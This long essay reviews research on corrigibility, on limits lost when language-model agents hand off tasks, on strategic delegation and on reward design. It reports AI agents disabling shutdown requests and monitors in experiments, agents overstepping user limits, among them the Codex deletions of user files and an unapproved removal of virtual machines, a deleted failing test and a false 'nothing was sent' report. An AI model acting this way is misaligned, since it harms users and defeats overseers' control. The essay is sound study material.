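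Suppose a robot can reach a target by a direct path, which crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, or by a detour to a button that disables the request. Under the original goal, the direct path is worth 10 points if the robot refuses to shut down and 5 if it accepts, while the detour is worth 8 either way. With a bonus of 1, the new goal makes the direct path worth 10 points if the robot refuses and 11 if it accepts, and the detour worth 8 or 9, so the robot goes straight to the target and shuts down if asked. The agent collects its reward as soon as it chooses an action and cares about nothing later, so it gains nothing by preserving its goal. Hudson proves that the method works for any goal that does not reward its own preservation, with no loss of performance before an update request arrives.

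By itself, this method would not fix the construction machinery. The values under the old goal with updates refused are still 100 and 100.001, so the agent would again leave out the stop feature. Hudson therefore also lets the agent refuse updates to everything it builds, which removes the disadvantage of building correctable helpers. He then gives the agent a penalty, larger than any difference its other choices could make, for any action listed as creating an uncorrectable agent. Hudson proves that an agent with this goal is corrigible, and that every agent it builds, directly or through other agents, is corrigible in the same way.

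Hudson therefore proves inheritance, provided that someone can supply the list. Hudson leaves a full definition to later work and suggests that, for now, the list could consist of actions that train a neural network on an uncorrectable goal. That list would miss the crane software, Holtman's engine line and Armstrong's locked shares. The approach also brings back the penalty that Soares and colleagues distrusted, along with the incentive to look for designs the list leaves out. The theorem rules out a loss of performance only when performance is measured by a goal that already includes the penalty. By the original goal, the agent still gives up the 0.001 points, so Hudson has settled the conflict between the fourth and fifth requirements in favor of the fourth.

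*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, so no general procedure could complete the list by inspecting programs. The proof relies on the fact that no program can predict whether an arbitrary program will stop. For the same reason, the house-builder has no general way to calculate a safe trial period for a stair-planner. Checking whether an agent violates corrigibility within a limited number of steps is feasible.

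Nayebi's own design ranks five utilities so that deferring to humans and keeping the off switch accessible always outweigh the task. A new agent inherits these values by definition, because the action that starts it copies them from its parent. If an agent wrote the crane software as an ordinary file, the agent's designers would have to rely on its other values, such as a penalty for irreversible effects, to prevent harm.

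Hudson's experiments test whether an agent itself accepts correction. They used a grid world like the robot's, where a shutdown request came with 90 percent probability. Agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89 percent of tests in one setting and 92 percent in the other, while no other version exceeded 10 percent. Agents that could not refuse a shutdown request mostly learned to disable it, doing so in 63 and 80 percent of tests.

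Hudson also gave three language models coding problems that they could pass only by cheating, and told them to cheat. A monitor read their reasoning and would block their code if it detected cheating. When the models could switch the monitor off, they did so 73 percent of the time on average, compared with 1 percent when the prompt described the transformed goal. But that prompt told them to act as though they would disable the monitor "without actually disabling the monitor", so the result may show only that the models followed a direct instruction. None of the experiments let an agent build another agent.

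## How limits are lost when language-model agents hand down tasks

In Soares and colleagues' example, the construction agent built machines without a stop feature because it gained slightly by leaving the feature out. A language-model agent can create a subagent without limits, even when it gains nothing from doing so, by leaving the limits out of the message that assigns the work.

Suppose a homeowner asks an orchestrator to compare window suppliers and prepare an order, but not to place it until the homeowner has approved the color. The orchestrator tells a purchasing agent to prepare an order with the cheapest supplier, and adds that the owner would like to see the color. The purchasing agent tells a third agent to order 12 white windows from that supplier, and the third agent places the order. Both handoffs kept the goal of buying windows cheaply, but the first reduced the approval requirement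 to a preference and the second left it out. The purchasing agent could also have written that the color was settled, as if the homeowner had already approved it.

Goals survive a handoff more easily than limits because the next agent can't do much without a goal. If a message leaves out the task, somebody will probably notice, but a message that leaves out a limit still looks complete. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, point out that agents summarize their progress as what they have done and what remains. Such a summary can be coherent without mentioning what the agent must not do.

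*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem constraint drift, and defines it as a safety constraint's loss of "operational force" while agents work. A constraint has operational force if it is available when an agent acts, is attached to the authority under which the agent acts, and can be checked against the action's effects. People must also be able to work out afterward why the system allowed the action. By this definition, a constraint can stay in the first prompt for the whole task and still drift if the agent with the tools never sees it.

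Li and colleagues describe five overlapping kinds of drift, with examples from programming. An agent's memory can turn a ban on deleting files outside one folder into an instruction to clean up irrelevant files. Permission to read a file can widen into permission to edit it. A secret key can end up in a message between agents. An agent can delete a file without leaving any evidence that someone authorized the deletion. In the fifth kind, an agent deletes a failing test so it can report success. This is close to the Goodhart problems of badly rewarded subagents, because the agent's score rises when it ignores the limit, whereas the other four kinds can happen when no agent gains anything.

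### How losses add up along a chain

A longer chain gives agents more chances to lose a limit. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, express this with the formula

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ,

where ε is the chance that a single handoff fails to preserve the principal's intent and k is the number of handoffs. If ε is 0.03, the loss is 14.1 percent after 5 handoffs and 26.3 percent after 10. The 3 percent is an illustration and not a measurement.

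The formula assumes that every handoff carries the same risk and that handoffs fail independently of each other. If every agent instead dropped the same 3 percent of limits because of their wording and always kept the rest, the loss would be 3 percent after one handoff and still 3 percent after 10. This could happen if all the agents run on the same model and summarize in the same way. The risk could also grow, because each handoff might leave the limit vaguer and so easier to drop. If the risk started at 3 percent and doubled at every handoff, the loss would be 68 percent after 5 handoffs.

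The formula also leaves out the possibility that a later agent recovers a lost condition. If the third agent in the windows example could read the homeowner's original request, it could restore the condition that the other two had lost.

### What happens when a requirement becomes advice

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a single handoff in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. In each of their office tasks, a reviewer with access to all the information first identified an unmet condition, such as a missing approval. A language model then wrote a handoff, and a separate executor read the handoff, but not the full policy, and chose an action. The researchers kept only cases where the reviewer had identified the condition correctly, so any loss had to occur after the review.

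In one example, a company wants to send a summary of its security controls to an outside party before a deadline, but nobody has given the required approval. The handoff mentions the missing approval but calls it a formality that should not delay the summary. The executor acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway. The handoff included all the facts, but the executor did not treat the missing approval as a reason to stop.

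When the handoff passed on the condition unchanged, the executor never chose a forbidden action. When the handoff left the next agent to sort out the approval, the condition lost its force in 76.7 percent of cases, and the executor chose the forbidden action in 60.8 percent. Repeated summarizing weakened or removed the condition in 97.2 percent of cases, but the executor chose the forbidden action in only 31.9 percent. When the handoff mentioned a similar case or an earlier exception, the condition lost its force in 38.3 percent of cases, and the executor chose the forbidden action in 24.2 percent.

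These percentages don't show how often ordinary handoffs go wrong. Sun and colleagues created circumstances meant to weaken the conditions, such as an existing plan or repeated assurances that the risk was low. They also told the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop for mere caveats. An executor with different instructions might have stopped more often, and the researchers' later tests confirm this.

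In those tests, Sun and colleagues ran each of 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, through two executor setups. Without any repair, the executors chose the forbidden action 85.2 percent of the time. This fell to zero when the handoff included a full description of the condition, stating that the work had to stop, what was missing, who could supply it and what the executor could do in the meantime. The instruction to stop mattered most. In a related test, adding only a label marking the condition as blocking the action also reduced forbidden actions to zero, while adding only the missing requirement left them at 73.4 percent.

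The researchers also tried leaving the handoffs as they were and telling the executors to check whether they had authorization. Forbidden actions fell to 1.6 percent, almost as low as with the repaired handoffs. But 95.3 percent of the handoffs were still damaged, so another agent that read them later without the same instruction could make the original mistake. A principal that checks only the first executor's behavior would miss the damage.

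### Summaries an agent writes for itself

An agent can also lose its limits without delegating anything. On a long task, the software around a language model often replaces the earlier history with a summary to save space, and the summary may leave out limits the agent was given. The agent then works from that summary much as a helper works from a handoff, which fits Demski and Garrabrant's view that a future self and a helper pose a similar problem.

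Ying and colleagues tested the consequences with five models in simulated jobs such as sorting email and managing databases. In some runs the agent kept its full history, including the limits, and in others it continued from a summary that left them out. The researchers also varied whether the agent had a tool it could use to break the limits. It always had a permitted way to do the job. Agents with the tool broke a limit in 9.3 percent of runs when they kept the full history and in 55 percent when they continued from the summary. Agents that continued from the summary without the tool never broke a limit.

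In ten further kinds of job, removing the limits led to violations in 62 percent of runs, and restoring them reduced this to zero with the same tools and pressure to finish. In four of these jobs, summaries that left out the limits led to violations in 87 percent of runs, while summaries that kept them led to none, so shortening the history caused no violations as long as the limits survived. The goal stayed the same throughout these runs, whereas in the portfolio experiments on goal drift the agents went on pursuing the wrong goal.

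Ying and colleagues themselves removed the limits, so their results show what can happen when limits are lost but not how often agents lose them. An agent that has lost a limit can still behave safely out of general caution. Across the ten further jobs, one model broke the missing limits in 30 percent of runs and another in 92 percent. This difference matters in teams because a cautious model may hand incomplete instructions to a less cautious one.

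### Teams doing ordinary office work

*MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 600 tasks that measures how well teams of agents respect a user's limits when nobody is trying to mislead them. The tasks come from eight areas, including finance, healthcare and law. In each task, the user asks for preparatory work and reserves certain actions for later approval. For example, a team may have to check the week's supplier payments and draft a batch for the user to approve. It must not pay anyone, although it has the tools to do so. An average task has about four required steps and three reserved actions, and 99 percent of the reserved actions are irreversible.

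The researchers call a task's limits its authorization boundary. At each handoff, a limit can be preserved, weakened or missing. Authorization drift occurs if a limit is weakened or missing by the time it should govern an agent's action. Widening a permission or treating a condition as already met counts as weakening.

In one task, a school has asked a clinic for a child's immunization record, and the user wants a team to prepare it for a nurse to review before anything goes out. The chief supervisor passes this limit on correctly to two team supervisors. The first forwards an empty message to its two workers. They reconstruct the task without the limit, and each sends the record to the school. The second team receives the limit, stops at a draft and asks the user what to do. The chief supervisor then reports that nobody has sent anything.

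Xu and colleagues compared single agents with two kinds of team. In a peer network, any agent can hand the work to any other. In a hierarchy, supervisors divide the work and pass it down to workers. The table gives averages over five models tested without added protection.

| Arrangement | Agents | Tasks completed | Tasks with an unauthorized action | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1 | 85.1% | 0.4% | 6 |
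| Peer networks | 2 to 8 | 85.7–87.0% | 0.6–0.8% | 10 |
| Hierarchy, one level of supervisors | 3 | 93.9% | 2.7% | 15 |
| Hierarchy, two levels | 7 | 98.1% | 11.7% | 33 |
| Hierarchy, three levels | 15 | 98.6% | 19.8% | 69 |

No single agent took an unauthorized action in more than 1 percent of tasks, whichever model it used. The third level of supervisors raised the task completion rate by only half a percentage point but raised the rate of unauthorized actions by 8.1 points, which looks like a bad trade for most users.

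The experiment can't show that depth alone caused the increase, because the deeper hierarchies also had more agents, more handoffs and more tool calls. The number of agents is probably not the main cause, since peer networks with eight agents did no worse than those with two. More tool calls explain only part of the increase. If every call carried the same risk as a single agent's, 69 calls would lead to an unauthorized action in about 5 percent of tasks, far below the observed 19.8 percent.

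The agents' instructions may explain some of the rest. Workers in the hierarchies had orders to finish their assignment "end-to-end" and use all relevant tools, and supervisors had to call any tool that still seemed useful before finishing. Peers had no such orders and could hand the work to a teammate or finish with an answer, so the comparison between hierarchies and peer networks is partly a comparison of instructions.

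### Where the limits disappeared

Xu and colleagues had a language model read the full record of each run to find where agents lost the limits. It traced 88 percent of the losses it found to the first handoff. Even in the deepest hierarchies, the figure was 72 percent. This doesn't fit a formula in which every handoff carries the same risk. However, about three-quarters of the losses came from teams led by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the result mostly reflects how one model restates a task.

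The losses happened even though the supervisors' instructions required every assignment to include a heading for the user's authorization boundary and another for the current state of authorization. A heading can remind an agent to mention the limits, but the agent still has to state them correctly.

Teams made up entirely of Sol lost the limit in about 45 percent of runs but took an unauthorized action in only 0.6 percent. Sol's workers seem to have stayed within the limit even when their instructions no longer included it. Teams of the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano lost the limit in only 1.2 percent of runs but took unauthorized actions in 5.2 percent.

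Xu and colleagues then put Sol in charge of Nano workers. These mixed hierarchies took an unauthorized action in 24.9 percent of tasks, compared with 1.0 percent for all-Sol hierarchies and 9.4 percent for all-Nano ones. A company might choose this combination to save money, with the expensive model planning and the cheap one doing most of the work. Testing each model as a single agent would give little warning, because each took an unauthorized action in at most 1 percent of tasks in that setting.

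Xu and colleagues conclude that deeper hierarchies give agents more opportunities to act on the loss of a limit, but don't lose limits more often. This conclusion fits the mixed team better than some of the other teams. With Qwen3.7 Plus in the deepest hierarchy, agents took unauthorized actions in 33.5 percent of tasks, but the language model that checked the records found a lost limit in only 1.3 percent. So in at least 32 percent of tasks, an agent did something the user had reserved with no recorded loss to explain it. The checking model missed about a sixth of the losses that humans found in a validation set, but that is far too few to account for the difference.

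Many of these agents therefore seem to have received the limit and violated it anyway. Such a team would need a way to block actions that violate the limit, as well as better handoffs.

### Checking each action or narrowing each permission

Darapaneni and colleagues recommend that no agent pass on more authority than it has. In their example, an instruction hidden in a document leads a government department's agent to ask another agent to issue a refund. The department's agent has no right to make payments, so the system refuses to pass that right on. But they leave open whether this rule limits the losses in real chains of agents.

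Xu and colleagues tested a version of this idea against a central check. In both methods, a separate agent first reads the user's original request and the list of available tools, then writes a rule for each tool. Each rule specifies what the agents may use the tool on and whether they may use it now, only after approval, or never. In the supplier example, the agents may draft the payments now but issue them only after the user approves the batch.

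The central check keeps these rules outside the team. Whenever an agent tries to use a tool, the check compares the call with the original rules, then allows it, refuses it or refers it to the user. The check doesn't rely on the supervisor's message, so a limit still applies if the supervisor leaves it out.

With the narrowing policy, each handoff includes a copy of the rules. Another language model can tighten this copy to suit the next agent's job, and ordinary code prevents it from loosening any rule. The model's input includes the job and the inherited rules but not the user's original request.

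| | Central check | Narrowing policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an unauthorized action | 0.4–5.2% | 0–0.2% |
| Required tool calls blocked | up to 3.5% | up to 54.5% |
| Largest fall in completed tasks | 4.5 points | 36.3 points |
| Extra text processed | 6.6–19.3% | 16.2–42.0% |

The narrowing policy almost eliminated unauthorized actions, but often by preventing the agents from doing their jobs. A supervisor may not know which tools the agents below its workers will need, and no agent further down can restore a lost permission. By the same compounding formula, if each handoff had a 10 percent chance of removing a tool that the task needed, the chance of losing it after three handoffs would be about 27 percent.

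The central check reduced unauthorized actions for every model and lowered the completion rate by only 1.6 points on average. For the mixed team of Sol and Nano, it cut unauthorized actions from 12.5 to 2.0 percent of tasks across all team arrangements. The check had flagged most of the remaining unauthorized actions, but they went ahead because the experiment had no live user and approved every request automatically. When Xu and colleagues replayed the runs and refused every request, unauthorized actions fell to 0.1 percent or less. The refusals lowered the completion rate by at most 1.1 points for five of the six sets of models and by 5.8 points for Sol. Much of the protection therefore depends on the user reading requests before approving them.

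The check can enforce only limits that can be inferred from the request. Every task in the benchmark states its limits, but real users leave many unstated. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a project folder probably won't add that it should leave the rest of the computer alone. The rules specify what each tool may be used on, so a good check might still catch an obvious overreach, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

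### The Codex file deletions

In July 2026, several users reported this kind of overreach by GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The developer Joey Kudish said the model finished its task correctly and then began a cleanup nobody had requested. According to Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, Kudish said a subagent had received a wrong or incomplete file path and started deleting files from his home directory, which holds a user's personal files. He recovered the deleted files from backups.

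The investor Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on his Mac. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* describes a subagent that was reviewing work during a cleanup. It reportedly misread a reference to the home directory and ran a command to delete the whole directory, which Shumer stopped partway through. Another user, Bruno Lemos, lost the contents of a live database after the model ran destructive tests on it. The accounts of that case don't mention a subagent.

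Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that the company had investigated "a handful of reports". He said the deletions happened most often when users had given Codex full access to their computer without a sandbox, which confines a program to a restricted area, and without automatic review of its actions. The model would try to set up a temporary directory by changing $HOME, the variable that normally holds the location of the home directory. It would then make "an honest mistake" and delete the real home directory instead.

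The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* adds that OpenAI called such deletions extremely rare but said they should not happen even in this unprotected mode. In August, Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reported that OpenAI had changed Codex to check the target of every deletion command before running it.

Xu and colleagues introduce their benchmark with Shumer's case, and write that the user's request never authorized full access to the files. Shumer acknowledged using full-access mode, so the agent was technically able to delete them, but giving an agent access to files is different from asking it to delete them. The limit was the scope of the cleanup, and nothing in the software enforced it.

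The case fits authorization drift only loosely. In Kudish's account, the handoff garbled the location of the work, not a prohibition. The mistake OpenAI describes could happen without a handoff, since a single agent could confuse the two directories just as easily. Subagents may still make such mistakes harder to catch, because the user sees less of what they are doing.

### Why a lost limit is not a rival goal

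The evidence from the Codex cases suggests that the agents did not want to destroy the files they deleted. They gained nothing from the deletions. By the test that Kenton and colleagues applied to the mouse, an agent that wanted the files gone should adapt its methods to keep deleting them, but there is no report of an agent looking for another way to delete files after someone stopped it. The model also described the database loss as a mistake, although a model hiding its intentions could write the same thing.

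In the immunization example, the chief supervisor told the user that nobody had sent the record, although two workers had. It had passed on the order not to send anything, so if its teams didn't tell it what had happened, it would have written this false report in good faith. Stojanovska and colleagues found a similar gap in reporting when their executors failed to mention that a website had blocked them.

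The experiments by Ying and colleagues give stronger evidence, because they changed only what the agents knew about their limits. The violations stopped when the agents were told their limits again, even though they could still use the forbidden tools. An agent with a rival goal would have had the same reason to use those tools, though it might have stopped if it suspected a test.

Still, the agents' aims may not be quite what their users want. According to Ticong, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 warns that the model can be too persistent and assume it may do anything that isn't explicitly prohibited. In one internal case, a user approved the removal of three named virtual machines (simulated computers). The agent couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and deleted the work on them. The names made the user's limit clear, and the agent had received it directly.

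Such an agent has part of the user's goal and gives too little weight to the rest. Suppose the homeowner values having the windows a day sooner at 10 points but would lose 500 points if they were the wrong color. If the third agent knows only about the 10 points, it will order the windows immediately. Like the stair-builder that takes space from the kitchen, it has no desire to harm the part of the house it spoils.

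The difference affects which remedies will work. Checking the target of a deletion command should prevent most cases in which an agent confuses two directories. It would do much less to stop an agent whose goal was to get rid of the files, because it could overwrite them with blank pages instead.

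## When a different goal for the subagent serves the principal

The agent that ordered the windows too early did harm because it lacked part of the homeowner's goal. But a principal can sometimes get more of what it wants by deliberately giving a subagent a different goal. This can work because other people respond to what the subagent wants, or because the subagent is too limited to serve the principal's goal well by pursuing it directly.

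### Delegates who carry out threats

Suppose a driver knocks down a homeowner's fence and refuses to pay for the $1,000 of damage. The homeowner would win in court, but suing costs $1,200, so the driver can ignore a threat to sue. An insurance company in the same position might sue, because other drivers would stop paying if it let this one off. If its reputation in later cases is worth more than the $200 it would lose by suing, then suing is worthwhile, and a driver who knows this will pay without going to court.

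Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) illustrates this point with car insurance and adds that an agent whose instructions can't be changed can have the same effect. A company willing to pay up to $20,000 for a house could send a buyer authorized to pay only $16,000, at a time when its directors can't meet for months to raise the limit. A seller who knows this must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

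In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) gives a game in which an opponent chooses left or right and the principal then chooses up or down. After left, the principal does best with up, which gives it 5 points and the opponent 3. After right, it does best with down, which gives it 1 point and the opponent 5. The opponent therefore goes right. If the principal instead irreversibly hands its move to a delegate who always gains more from up, going right would leave the opponent with only 2 points, so the opponent goes left and the principal gets 5. Even if the delegate's 2 points came out of the principal's 5, the principal would keep 3.

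Schelling's harsher examples are the thugs and sadists whom extortionists hire to collect money. Delegates can also make promises credible. Schelling had heard that where business morality is weak, some firms choose directors from cultures with a reputation for honesty.

### Two firms and their managers

*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) applies the idea to owners who hire managers. Suppose two firms make the same product and the profit on each unit is 12 − Q, where Q is their total output. If one firm makes q units, the other earns the most by making (12 − q)/2 units. When both managers maximize profit, each firm makes 4 units and earns 4 × 4 = 16.

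If one owner can commit its manager to producing 6 units, the rival's best response is to produce 3. The profit per unit falls to 3, so the committed firm earns 18 and the rival 9. But with the rival at 3 units, a manager who shared the owner's goal would cut back to 4.5 and earn 20.25. A rival that foresaw this would not have gone down to 3. The owner therefore needs a manager who wants to produce more than the owner would.

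A bonus of 3 for each unit sold would be enough. The manager then acts as though each unit earned 15 − Q, so the best response to 3 units is (15 − 3)/2 = 6. The bonus need not cost the owner anything overall, because the owner can lower the manager's fixed salary to match. Fershtman and Judd get the same effect by rewarding the manager for a mixture of profit and sales revenue. If each unit costs 6 to make, a manager rewarded equally for profit and revenue ignores half of that cost, which is 3 per unit, the same as the bonus.

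In Fershtman and Judd's model, the owner doesn't yet know how strong demand will be or what production will cost. The owner therefore wants a manager who can adjust to what happens, which a fixed order to make 6 units wouldn't allow.

The rival's owner can do the same. If both owners choose their managers' incentives this way, each settles on a bonus of 2.4, and each firm makes 4.8 units and earns 11.52. Each would earn 16 if neither offered a bonus, but an owner who dropped the bonus alone would earn only 10.24. Customers gain because they get more of the product at a lower price.

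Which difference between the manager's goal and the owner's is useful depends on how the firms compete. Fershtman and Judd show that when firms with somewhat different products compete by setting prices, each owner wants a manager who keeps prices high, because the rival will then raise its prices too, and both owners gain. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, reached the same pair of results. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* points out that with more elaborate contracts, delegates can sometimes reach cooperative outcomes even in a game they play only once. In the example, cooperating firms would each produce 3 units and earn a profit of 18.

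### What the other side has to believe

A commitment can't influence a rival that doesn't know about it. If the rival is unaware of the bonus of 3 and keeps making 4 units, the manager makes 5.5 and the owner earns 13.75, which is less than the 16 it would earn without the bonus. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argues that hidden contracts cannot work as commitments if everyone knows both that some contract solves the usual problems of motivating the agent and that the principal and agent have the same preferences about income and effort. He also shows that this conclusion can change when these conditions fail.

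Some evidence suggests that disclosure matters in practice. In a University of Chicago dissertation, Bloomfield found that firms tied executives' pay to revenue more often when they had more to gain from committing to compete aggressively, but only when they credibly disclosed the pay. Rivals seemed to adjust their production in response to disclosed contracts, and he found no similar pattern for undisclosed ones. He calls part of this evidence descriptive, so other differences between the firms might explain that part.

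The owner must also be unable to change the contract. Once the rival has settled on 3 units, the owner would gain by canceling the bonus, and a rival that expects this has no reason to hold back. Fershtman and Judd assume that firms rarely change their managers' contracts. That kind of commitment may be harder to arrange with software. A company could publish its bargaining program to make the program's goal visible to everyone, but it could also quickly replace the program.

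*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) explores a related idea, which is to give a language-model agent a surrogate goal so that a blackmailer has something less harmful to threaten. Suppose a homeowner's bargaining agent cares as much about a cheap garden statue as about the house. If the statue is slightly easier to smash, a blackmailer will threaten it instead of the house, and the homeowner will lose only the statue if the bargaining fails.

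Unlike an agent that never gives in, this agent leaves the blackmailer no worse off, so the blackmailer has no reason to resist the arrangement. But the blackmailer has to believe the agent really cares about the statue. Some versions also make the agent give in less often to threats against the house. If the blackmailer then ignores the statue, the homeowner may be worse off than with an ordinary agent.

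### Rewards for a learner that explores badly

A different goal can help even when nobody is watching. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separate the score by which a designer judges an agent from the reward that the agent learns from. They call a reward r* optimal if it gives the designer the highest average score when this particular agent uses it:

r* = arg max E[F(h)],

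where h is everything that happens to the agent while it uses a given reward, F(h) is the designer's score for that history, and E is the average over the environments the agent might face. The designer's own score is one of the candidate rewards, so the optimal reward can never do worse than it.

It can do much better, as Singh, Lewis and colleagues found with a simulated bird in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. The bird lived for 10,000 steps in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. One corridor had a worm at its end, which the bird could detect only from the same square. Whenever the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designer's score was the number of worms eaten.

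| Reward | Average worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random actions) | 60.5 |
| Eating and novelty | 408.7 |

The bird with the designer's own goal did far worse than one that moved at random. It planned its actions carefully, but its model of the world didn't include where it had already looked. It therefore expected worms in places where it had found them before, and got stuck. The best reward found gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to actions the bird had not recently taken in the same place. This reward made the bird search the corridors systematically. Potential-based rewards could not have fixed the problem, because they leave the best policy unchanged and this bird could not work out the best policy.

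The novelty reward only partly made up for the bird's poor memory. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) found that, in a longer run of the same task, a bird with the best reward ate 0.0745 worms per step, while a bird that kept track of the corridors it had checked ate 0.1153.

### Why identical goals are the wrong test

A subagent's value to its principal depends on how well things turn out by the principal's goal, given what the subagent can do and how others will respond to it. A principal that insisted on a subagent with exactly its own goal would choose the manager who earns 16 over the one who earns 18, and the bird that finds one worm over the one that finds 400. A stair-builder that cares about the whole house but can't predict where the pipes will go may do more damage than one that cares only about building stairs inside a marked rectangle.

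This test is harder to apply than checking for identical goals, because the principal has to predict or observe what the subagent will do. Even given the results above, if a subagent shares the principal's goal and nobody else is reacting to it, the principal can usually expect to benefit when the subagent improves. If their goals differ, the principal has to check again after each improvement.

Human drives are the standard example of a search that produced the wrong objective, but they also show how a different objective can help. Singh and colleagues cite an argument by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels that such drives are useful to creatures with a limited understanding of the world. If people fully understood causes and probabilities, they would have more descendants by simply wanting as many as possible.

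### When the subagent improves or the situation changes

A designer who gives a limited subagent a different goal risks harm if the subagent later becomes more capable. In another experiment by Sorg and colleagues, the bird could see the worm, up to 8 steps away, but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. When the bird could plan a few steps ahead, a novelty reward helped, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning would have. Once it could plan 8 steps ahead, the designer's own goal was the best reward. The researchers conjecture that a different reward generally helps less as agents become less limited.

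Each planning depth had its own reward, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm an outdated reward would do. But a bird that could see and reach every worm would probably explore when it should be eating if it gave novelty almost seven times as much weight as eating. This is Garrabrant's problem of relative scale, because the design works only while one part stays weak.

The reward may also need to be precise. In a task from the 2009 paper, the designer scored an agent only for eating, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. Penalizing thirst made the agent eat more, but only when the penalty was within a narrow range around 0.04. Some other rewards made the agent avoid thirst so strongly that it ate less.

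Designers can reduce the danger by tying the extra reward to the weakness itself. In one of Sorg's environments, the bird could not tell two squares of a dark room apart, and it kept going in and out of the same side because it predicted that it might come out on the other. The best reward penalized the bird for being in places where its predictions kept failing, so it learned to walk around the room. With the same reward in another environment, where a strong fan blew the bird back, it ate 78 worms per 1,000 steps, compared with 34 with the designer's own goal and 81 with a reward tuned to the fan. The penalty should also mostly disappear if the bird learns to predict the room correctly, whereas a reward for novelty would remain.

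A designer could also keep adjusting the reward during the agent's lifetime, using a method that Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) developed in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*. This method suits agents like the bird, which cannot interfere with the adjustments. An agent capable enough to foresee a change to its goal might try to prevent it, for the reasons Omohundro gave.

Greater capability is less of a problem for commitments, because the sales bonus doesn't depend on any weakness in the manager. A more capable manager might fake sales or take money from the rival to compete less hard, but the owner would face similar risks with most forms of pay. Changes in the situation are more serious, because the owner has deliberately given up the power to respond to them.

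If the rival closes down, the owner would earn the most, 36, from 6 units, but a manager with a bonus of 3 makes 7.5 units and earns the owner 33.75. If the firms start competing on price, the owner needs to discourage sales. Timing can matter too. Mujumdar and Pal find in *Strategic Managerial Incentives in a Two Period Cournot Duopoly* that when production happens over two periods and costs stay the same or fall moderately, the firm whose manager maximizes profit can become the leader, while the firm whose manager maximizes sales follows.

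The owner can plan for some of these changes without weakening the commitment. For example, the contract could end the bonus if the rival closes, since the rival is unlikely to give up a profit of 9 just to trigger that clause. But the owner can't list changes it doesn't foresee, and a general right to cancel the bonus would make it useless as a commitment.

Some of these changes happen because the other side makes its own commitment. Schelling imagines the buyer and seller of a house bargaining by letter, where each can make a binding final offer. If the buyer commits to paying no more than $16,000 when the seller has already mailed a commitment to take no less than $19,000, there is no sale, even though the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer.

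## Designs for keeping the parts aligned

Under Eliezer Yudkowsky's non-adversarial principle, designers of a principal whose parts have different aims should not depend on making each part strong enough to stop the others from doing harm. They should never run a process that searches for ways to defeat its operators, even if they expect the search to fail. Demski and Garrabrant extend the concern to the parts of a single agent, arguing that an agent should not rely on outsmarting its own parts unless it has a strong reason to think it always can.

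Suppose the owners of a house-builder don't want it to use the internet. They could disconnect its computers, but it would still look for a way to connect. That search would waste computing time if it failed, and if it succeeded, it would probably find a route the owners never thought of, because they would have blocked any they knew about. Yudkowsky's example is a program that produces cellphone signals by controlling how its computer uses memory. A house-builder that didn't want to go online would never run the search. The owners might still disconnect it as a backup, just as engineers put a concrete shell around a nuclear reactor designed not to melt down.

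The principle is hard to follow because a useful search can include a harmful one. A capable program that looks for any way to finish building a house will also consider ways to stop people from switching it off halfway through. Nobody has a general method for getting the useful search without the harmful one.

The principle can also seem too strict, since checks between parts are most useful when the designer doesn't fully trust any of them. Suppose a planner mistakenly designs a dangerous staircase 1 percent of the time, and a checker misses 1 percent of dangerous staircases. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 staircase in 10,000 is dangerous and gets through. But if the planner is trying to get a dangerous staircase past the checker and can submit 300 different ones, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being missed, it succeeds about 95 percent of the time.

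The same checker is therefore very useful against mistakes but nearly useless against an opponent. This supports keeping the checks and designing the parts so that none of them tries to get around them. The central check that Xu and colleagues tested on teams of language-model agents fits this approach, because it caught unauthorized actions in tasks where nobody was trying to mislead the agents.

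### Parts that are not agents

The most direct way to prevent a conflict between agents is to have only one. To choose a staircase, the house-builder could list the possible designs, score each by a fixed rule and take the best. With 20 step heights, 20 widths, 25 positions and 2 shapes, it would score 20,000 designs. This process wouldn't try to get more timber or keep itself running, so it wouldn't conflict with the house-builder's goals.

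This removes the conflict of aims but not the errors in the scoring rule. If the rule favors small stairwells, the search will still return one that is 20 centimeters wide. The house-builder also has to include in the rule everything it cares about, such as the space the kitchen needs.

The method's safety depends on what kinds of candidates the search can choose. A list of measurements can't do anything by itself. But if the candidates are complete construction plans, with messages to suppliers and software for the cranes, the highest-scoring plan may do serious harm when the house-builder carries it out, even though no part of the search was aimed at causing harm. And if the candidates are programs that design stairs, the search may find one with an objective of its own.

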